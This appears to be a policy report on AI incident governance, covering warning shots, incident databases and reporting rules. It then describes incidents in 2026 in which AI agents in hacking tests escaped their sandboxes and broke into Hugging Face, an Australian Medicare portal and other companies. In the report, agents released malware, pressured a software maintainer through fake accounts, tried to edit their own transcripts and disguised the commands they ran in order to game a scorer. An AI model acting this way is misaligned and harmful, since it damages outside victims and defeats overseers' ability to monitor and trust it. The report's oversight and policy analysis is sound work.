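*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper, gives another reason for doubt. It models two sides racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, in a situation where a disaster would hurt both sides whoever caused it.

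In a simplified version of the argument, let *W* be the value of winning the race, *S* the value of coming second, *D* the loss from a disaster and *p* the probability of that disaster. The leader can expect *W* − *pD* and the follower *S* − *pD*, so the advantage of leading is *W* − *S*. Because *pD* cancels out, a warning shot that convinces both sides that *D* is larger does not change their reasons for wanting to be first.

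It can even speed up the race. If each side believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the advantage of leading becomes *W* − *S* plus *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of disaster. A larger *D* increases that advantage, so each side has more reason to hurry.

In the model, the winner takes nearly everything and the rules of the race stay fixed. The incentives change if a warning shot is severe enough for regulators to impose liability or make the winner share its gains. Advocates of planning ahead can accept all of this, since they mostly hope to influence governments. But the model counts against the idea that frightened companies would slow down voluntarily.

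### Waiting for a disaster, and using one badly

Some campaigners say they have heard colleagues remark that "we just have to hope for warning shots". They find this callous and a convenient reason to put off persuading people. They think that work is the same whether or not a disaster is coming.

That is mostly right, but expecting a policy window changes some priorities. A group that expects one might draft a law that has no chance of passing this year, or get to know officials who have no reason to act yet. The oil spill legislation that stalled for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez would have seemed a waste of effort to anyone who expected politics to change only gradually. A sensible plan should also be worth following if no warning shot comes.

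The first serious event might also be so large that nobody gets to apply its lessons. Evidence of small failures makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and nobody can test the possibility in advance. This risk is a good reason not to rely on warning shots, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ones that occur.

A crisis can also strengthen people whose plans have little to do with it, as September 11 strengthened the officials who wanted to invade Iraq. Something like this may already have happened with AI in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed well despite apparently using much less computing power than its American rivals. The release probably helped opponents of American controls on chip exports, who could say the controls had failed, although some analysts argued that it made the controls more important because each chip was now worth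 more. A dangerous AI system is also usually an impressive one, so a government might respond to an accident by building its own version faster and more secretly.

Other sceptics expect warning shots to lead to too much regulation. People seem to tolerate deaths caused by human drivers much better than deaths caused by driverless cars, and they might treat other AI systems the same way. Advance planning only partly answers either worry, because supporters of bad plans can prepare too. It does at least give critics time to examine a proposal before anyone is in a hurry to pass it.

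### Two attempts to find the conditions

Two studies have looked at past crises to find out when a warning shot leads to international action. One is the essay on AI policy that credits the IAEA with the speed of the Chernobyl conventions. It also covers Three Mile Island, the ozone layer and COVID-19, and asks which of them led to agreements between governments. It names five conditions that help:

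- an existing institution with experts and the standing to bring governments together;
- clear evidence of the cause;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political interests that point the same way;
- a solution that is ready to use.

The ozone case meets these conditions best. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, but industry held off regulation for ten years. In 1985, other scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. By then the UN's environment programme had a framework for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing a treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which has eliminated about 98 percent of the production and use of these chemicals. The hole made the danger vivid, but it would probably have had much less effect in 1975, before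 the treaty framework and the substitutes existed.

COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, and the true toll is probably several times that, yet it led to much weaker cooperation. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm reached every country, but governments disagreed about where the virus had come from, and rich countries bought up vaccines for themselves. A pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

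Wilkinson and colleagues chose to study the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 because governments had handled them differently. From desk research and expert interviews, they concluded that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once: shared harm, capable institutions, agreement about the cause, and officials with the authority to act quickly. Chatham House adds that narrow technical crises may be easier to handle than broad ones, because experts in fields such as finance and computer security already have some authority.

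Neither study can show that its conditions are the right ones. The essay has four main cases and five conditions, so many explanations fit equally well, and it chose the cases partly because people often mention them in debates about AI. Chatham House has three cases and four conditions, and it chose the cases for the kind of response they had received, which is close to choosing them by their outcome. Some conditions are also hard to judge without knowing the result. For example, knowing that governments signed a treaty makes it easy to say that political interests were aligned in 1987.

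The studies agree that having an institution in place beforehand helps a great deal and that the amount of harm is a poor guide to what follows. The other evidence supports both points. The studies are less informative about what one country might do alone. The essay counts only international agreements as success, so it treats Three Mile Island as a case that produced none, although the accident led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States.

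AI falls short on most of these conditions. If an AI system damaged a power grid, investigators might disagree for months over whether to blame the model, the company using it or an outside attacker. No international body for AI had both the technical staff and the diplomatic standing of the IAEA.

Chatham House proposed that governments draft treaties in advance, in sections they could combine to suit the crisis. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits another group of refrigerant chemicals, is a precedent for drafting early, since American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it. Chatham House also recommended giving the safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, with enough funding to fill it, and using their international network as a base for rapid-response teams from allied countries. It published these ideas in March 2026, four months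 before the American institute lost its director.

### What anyone could have used in June 2026

The most developed tools were public lists of incidents. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news stories, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also searches the news. A third list, AIAAIC, accepts reports from the public.

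These lists are useful for finding examples but cannot show whether AI is getting more dangerous. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that reports can rise because each system fails more often, because people use more systems, or because journalists have become more interested. The paper compares 75 driverless-car incidents in the database with the collision reports that California requires from companies. News stories reached the database an average of 170 days after the event, and the paper concludes that statistical models could not identify the level of risk from such data alone. It suggests that panels of experts should judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control, as health officials do with diseases.

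An agent's failure is especially hard to understand from a news story. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. The first is how the developer built the system, including its training data. The second is the system's circumstances, such as having access to more tools than the task required. The third is errors in carrying out the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding a message.

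To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of record:

- activity logs, including the instructions the agent received, the reasoning it wrote down and every action it took;
- documents about the system and its recent changes, and in serious cases access to the same version of the model so that they can repeat the event;
- details of the agent's tools, what it did with them and how it got access to them.

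The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft repaired the flaw. But outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway, and a repair for one problem might not fix the other.

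Companies also have to keep the records. In 2025, Anthropic normally stored what users and models wrote for 30 days, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. Short storage protects privacy, but an investigator who learns of an incident after two months may find that the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend longer storage for risky uses, such as agents that can spend a person's money. Regulators spent fourteen years getting a complete record of trades after the 2010 flash crash, so record-keeping is a problem to solve before an incident.

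#### Reporting within 24 hours

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, made the proposal that would give a government agency the strongest powers. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. The case would set out claims, with evidence, about what the model cannot do, such as help an amateur attack a power station. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to the agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

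This definition partly addresses the complaint that people will explain away a warning shot, because a company that has said in writing that its model cannot do something would find it harder to call the first example a minor bug. The definition also covers near misses, which American nuclear plants already have to report. In 2024, one plant had to notify the NRC that a backup containment structure had been out of order for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger.

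Ortega acknowledges that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each case before release. A more serious gap is that the proposal covers only models that the public can use. Unless lawmakers extended it to models in internal use, which Ortega considers possible, a developer could lose control of an agent during testing and not have to report it. The proposal was also still an academic paper, whereas the drug bill of 1938 had gone through years of bargaining.

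#### Rules that wait for someone to get hurt

Two papers for a workshop in Seoul in the summer of 2026 examined the definitions that laws and databases were already using. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the definitions differ on whether an event without harm counts as an incident. This matters for AI agents because an agent could enter another organisation's computer, look around and leave without damaging anything.

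| Scheme | What it counts | Would it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Probably |
| OECD definition | Actual harm; possible harm is a separate "hazard" | Only as a hazard |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious damage, or breaches of basic rights | Probably not, unless it exposed personal data |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Only if the agent also deceived its developer in a way that greatly raised the risk |
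| Ortega's proposal | Anything that weakens a safety claim | Yes, if the model was public and the claims covered break-ins |

Under the California law, even losing control of a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI, whereas NASA has run one for aviation since 1976.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for full escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The rules worked well for sudden events with an obvious cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI. A case in which an agent had acted against its developer's intentions qualified only for an alert.

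Gomez and colleagues blame much of the weakness in existing laws on the requirement for confirmed harm. A developer may see someone steal a model, or see the model help with a weapon, but it cannot see what happens afterwards on other people's computers. By the time anyone confirms an injury, it is too late to prevent it. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate reports of a few types of event, whatever their consequences, including theft of a model, help with weapons of mass destruction and a developer's loss of control over its system. Governments already have a similar duty to tell the World Health Organization about even a single case of smallpox.

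A short list like that would cost companies little in a quiet year, but somebody still has to decide what counts as losing control. When asked which shock might lead to new regulation, the experts on the Dublin panel in June 2026 discussed cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of banks or other critical infrastructure. According to Bracy, they were concerned that AI was making cyberattacks cheaper and easier. None of their examples involved an agent that broke into a system during a test without any attacker wanting it to.

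## May to September 2026: the first major AI agent incidents

By the time the Dublin panel met in June 2026, Anthropic's models had already entered the systems of at least two outside organisations during tests, and nobody had noticed. The public began to hear about such cases in July, after Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion. AI companies then searched their old test records and found more cases.

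### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computers so it can decide what safeguards they need. For these tests, it switches off some of the usual safeguards and runs the models in an environment that should have no internet access. In July 2026, it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test.

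The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Some agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly expected the test to check how they had found it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then noted that it still needed a solution.

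The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also used a few accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and nobody was hurt.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
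| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
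| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Hugging Face told the public five days after the intrusion began. OpenAI took eight days to detect a problem and ten to announce its involvement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that on 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. By the evening of 19 July, OpenAI's agents had also gained control of part of the company's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool.

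In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* soon cited people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. The dates OpenAI published five weeks later support these sources' account of the delay.

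### Why the early alerts did not stop the tests

A hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like an attack. When the alert came on 27 June, staff correctly traced it to such a test and let the test continue. But the agents were already using OpenAI's internal systems in ways the test did not allow.

The staff who responded on 5 July found much stronger evidence but treated it mainly as a security fault. They took the damaged service offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's manufacturer. The tests resumed two days later, and agents were back on the internet the day after that.

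The leaders of that response did not understand that agents had been communicating with each other, although another OpenAI team had seen signs of it in late May. Similarly, a warning from United's pilots failed to reach other airlines before TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974, though at OpenAI the information only had to travel within one company.

OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mostly on agents that write code for its staff, and much less on research tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident, so it knew what to look for.

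Responsibility was also unclear because the intruder was a model, and security staff deal with intruders while alignment researchers deal with models that behave badly. OpenAI has since promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must report to senior people and who can stop a test. It concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

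### The Medicare statistics portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was not testing its hacking ability. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

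OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). In Australia it was already the early morning of 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. In Australian time, the delays were:

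- 54 days from the break-in to 12 August, by which date OpenAI's security team had documented it;
- 29 days from then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September;
- nine days until the prime minister's office heard;
- about five days until Albanese told the public, in a speech at the United Nations.

Services Australia learned of the break-in after 83 days, and the public learned of it after about 97 days. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement in the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after that intrusion began.

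The 54 days OpenAI took to find the incident are easier to excuse than the 29 days it then waited to contact Services Australia. It found the incident while searching records of billions of training and test runs, and nobody had told it where to look. By contrast, it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a connection to that attack. It was also under more pressure then, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the attacker, while Services Australia was not looking for anyone.

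OpenAI sent its email to Services Australia's address for tips from the public and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government was slow too, though by days rather than months. Its staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before ministers were ready.

An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June. Five weeks later, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case, warning others of the same danger.

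Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) that three other government systems might also have been affected. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

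### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It began notifying the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the incident affecting it.

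All three incidents occurred in hacking tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The three models behaved differently.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It realised that the company was real and continued in all four runs.
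- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real.

At first, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded in a second assessment that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking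 when they reran its case. Anthropic also reported in the second assessment that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records, so at least one victim suffered damage.

The assessment added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed it. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

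Anthropic had complete records and its own models to experiment on, and still needed about six weeks to revise its explanation. An outside investigator with only a press release could not have made that revision. Anthropic could examine the January case only because it had kept the records.

### A government test, Meta and Google

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July, when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. The model took unauthorised actions against real targets, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. The institute reported the incident on 4 August. Its later analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), explains that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting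 harm. In replays, telling the model that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

In this case, unlike the others, a public body ran the test. Government testers may be more independent than a company's staff, but the institute's test still reached a stranger who had not agreed to take part.

Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* appeared in August, and in September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google admitted the break-ins after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted theirs, when they had less to lose by doing so.

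| Incident | First access | Developer found it | Victim learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 to 20 July | By 16 July, on its own | 16 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

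In these cases, the public learned of an incident within a week only when the victim detected the agent and chose to disclose it. A law requiring companies to report incidents soon after discovering them would have shortened the Medicare delay by about four weeks, but it would not have shortened the months before anyone knew about the incident.

### How well they fit the definition of a focusing event

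The Hugging Face break-in was sudden for nearly everyone. OpenAI announced its role one day after connecting the incidents, which left little time to prepare a defence or build support. The people who had to answer for the Medicare case had more warning. OpenAI had about six weeks to prepare for public criticism, and the prime minister's office had a few days.

The incidents looked rarer in July than by autumn. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the attack on Hugging Face the first publicly known case of an autonomous system planning and carrying out such an attack. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most from May or June. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Companies run so many tests that they can expect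 break-ins even at that low rate, which makes it harder to call each new one rare.

The incidents easily meet the requirement of harm or possible harm. Agents copied private data, deleted records and took over servers, and the same actions could do serious damage in a hospital or a bank. But most of the harm was possible rather than actual, which makes it easier to dispute.

The incidents affected different kinds of victims. Anthropic did not name the companies its models had harmed, so the public could not identify with them or ask them what had happened. Hugging Face is well known to AI developers and computer security specialists, who form a community of interest in Birkland's sense, but most people have never used it. Medicare covers nearly everyone in Australia. The agent got much less from Medicare's portal than OpenAI's agents got from Hugging Face, yet the prime minister raised the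 case at the United Nations and the government set up a taskforce. This is only one comparison between two countries with different politics, but it suggests that the political response depended more on who the victim was than on how much data was taken.

Most of the cases lack the fifth property, that officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The Hugging Face case came close. In the other cases, the developer knew first and decided when to tell the victim, and in Australia the government then had some control over when to tell the public. Such a delay usually helps opponents of reform, but it can also cause a second scandal about secrecy, as happened with Cruise in 2023. Much of the Australian anger was about the 83-day delay.

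Most of all, the incidents lacked a victim people could see. Television showed oiled birds after the Exxon Valdez spill, and in 1937 newspapers could report the deaths of children who had taken Elixir Sulfanilamide. By contrast, the evidence an intrusion leaves is in log files. Even the Morris worm was easier to see, because it stopped people's computers from working.

### The Morris worm comparison

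The Foundation for American Innovation's essay on Hugging Face and the worm calls the 2026 break-in a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that arises from the ordinary interaction of parts in a complicated system and that people should therefore expect. In both the worm and the break-in, a program went further than its maker intended and entered other people's machines, but did little lasting damage. Somebody had also seen part of each problem beforehand. Berkeley had known of the flaw in its mail program, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May.

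The worm hit universities and laboratories across the United States, while the Hugging Face break-in mainly affected one company. The worm's victims all needed help on the same night and could not reach each other, so a shared telephone number was an obvious remedy. Hugging Face contained its intruder alone. A response centre that waits for calls could not have solved the problem in 2026, which was that victims did not know they had been affected.

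Morris had also released his program on purpose, so a court could convict him. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, because the offence depends on a person knowingly breaking in. OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If prosecutors cannot easily assign blame, pressure for new rules may grow, but it might also mean that nobody is held responsible.

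The worm also could not change its methods, so a repaired computer was safe from it. OpenAI's agents, however, found new ways out within days of a repair. This is probably the most important technical difference, because fixing each known flaw will not be enough.

### Warning shot, publicity or useful accident

OpenAI first called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", then in August called it a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world". Companies in trouble normally prefer a more reassuring description, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. But OpenAI could hardly claim that its layers of protection had worked, since its agents had got through several of them.

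Hutchins had a less generous explanation, calling the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", because a successful attack also advertises how capable the model is. OpenAI did use the statement to invite security teams to apply for access to the same models, which gives him some support. But the August report contains much that was bad publicity, including the missed alerts and evidence that OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the bad behaviour. OpenAI had also delayed its next model, Astra, by then.

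Other people drew lessons that suited their existing views. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, said the incident proved that AI safety needs openness. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Anthropic, which supports a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI, cited its own incidents as another reason for one. People had responded in much the same way to the Columbine shootings, although in 2026 they agreed about which program had done what.

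Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. People who already followed AI argued about it at length. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects their reactions, including an exchange between Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, and an OpenAI researcher who seemed shaken. Signs that the argument spread far beyond them in July are harder to find.

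A more hopeful view is that accidents like this are useful because they reveal a danger while it is still easy to fix. Clifford Stoll raised the same possibility about the worm in 1988. The best evidence for this view is that Anthropic began searching its records within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI's search also found the Medicare case. Without the Hugging Face incident, some of these others might never have been discovered.

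However, OpenAI had already had several smaller incidents it could have learned from in May, June and early July, and they did not prevent the break-in. The break-in was more useful because it happened to an outside organisation that could detect it and was willing to publish what it found. The industry would have learned much less if the agents had gone only to the organisations that noticed nothing.

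Sceptics can also argue that few voters will care about a break-in at another technology company. Hugging Face is in the same industry as OpenAI, the two companies cooperated afterwards, and the evening news didn't show customers having to change their passwords. People outside the industry may have seen it as a dispute between businesses. The Australian reaction indirectly supports this view, since politicians there responded much more strongly once the victim was a public service.

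### Polls and public attention

Americans were already uneasy about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

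These figures show that politicians who want to act on AI would have an audience, but they are weak evidence that the break-ins affected public opinion. People may be worried about jobs, schools or electricity bills. They can also be concerned about a problem without wanting officials to deal with it before others. A single poll taken after an event cannot show that the event changed anyone's mind. To measure that change, researchers would have to ask the same questions before and after July, or follow news coverage and searches from week to week, as the study of 18 hurricanes did.

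The dates of the disclosures give a rougher indication. From July to October, a new case or admission came out at least every few weeks, so journalists did not have to keep returning to the same story. This may have slowed the decline in attention that Downs described, or made break-ins seem routine. In Australia, official interest had not ended by December. On 23 November, two months after Albanese's speech, the government released its emails and messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, and the press was still working through them in the first week of December.

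## July to December 2026: company measures, outside investigators and the White House accord

On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers began work at OpenAI's offices. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside the company for longer periods, and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. No law required these measures, so their value depends on who can inspect the companies, who decides what the public learns, who pays, and who can end the arrangement.

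### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, the non-profit evaluator. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked for METR under contract. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2026), their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

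*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to their improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, the researchers found nine that had received work that started with this coordinator. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal answers.

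The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. Many looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they believed the scoring program would read them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent at some point appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples were small, but they show that investigators of agent incidents have to check whether the agent altered its own records, a problem crash investigators rarely face with flight recorders.

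OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the whole affair. The researchers therefore did not examine why staff let the tests continue after the June alert or resumed them in July. The public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

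OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

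Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future. This affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating over redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB does not have this worry, because an airline cannot refuse an investigation. Some critics blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted a law that would give investigators similar access after serious AI incidents.

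METR wants investigators to have more access. According to The Decoder, it has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. Investigators would use AI tools to search training data for how often similar behaviour had occurred during training. In the most thorough cases, they would remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changed. Investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry could not do this, although OpenAI's own findings suggest that training had rewarded some of the bad behaviour.

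### Evaluators who stay

METR could start so quickly because it had already done similar work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The companies therefore already knew which organization to turn to in July, much as governments knew to use the IAEA after Chernobyl.

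In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on 15 October. It explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help criminals or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can instead read the evidence and publish their conclusions.

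Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, with less access and more limited rights to publish. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

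OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay is reasonable when a report describes an unrepaired security flaw, a reason response teams have long accepted, but it is harder to justify when the report is merely embarrassing.

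METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large test of Anthropic's redaction rights. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

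METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Although it worked inside the company, it also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who could not see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

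### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Eight days later, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff tested smaller ones. OpenAI says the work caused significant costs and delays to its research.

It also now requires software to check the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. A serious alert goes to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Having a deadline is clearly better than having none, but the new rule might not have helped on 27 June, because staff had an explanation for that alert. The rule will work only if responders also ask whether the agents are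 staying inside the test.

OpenAI is also changing how its models behave, by rewarding them for stopping when a task is impossible and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in the public ChatGPT. OpenAI already had both in July but was not using them in the test.

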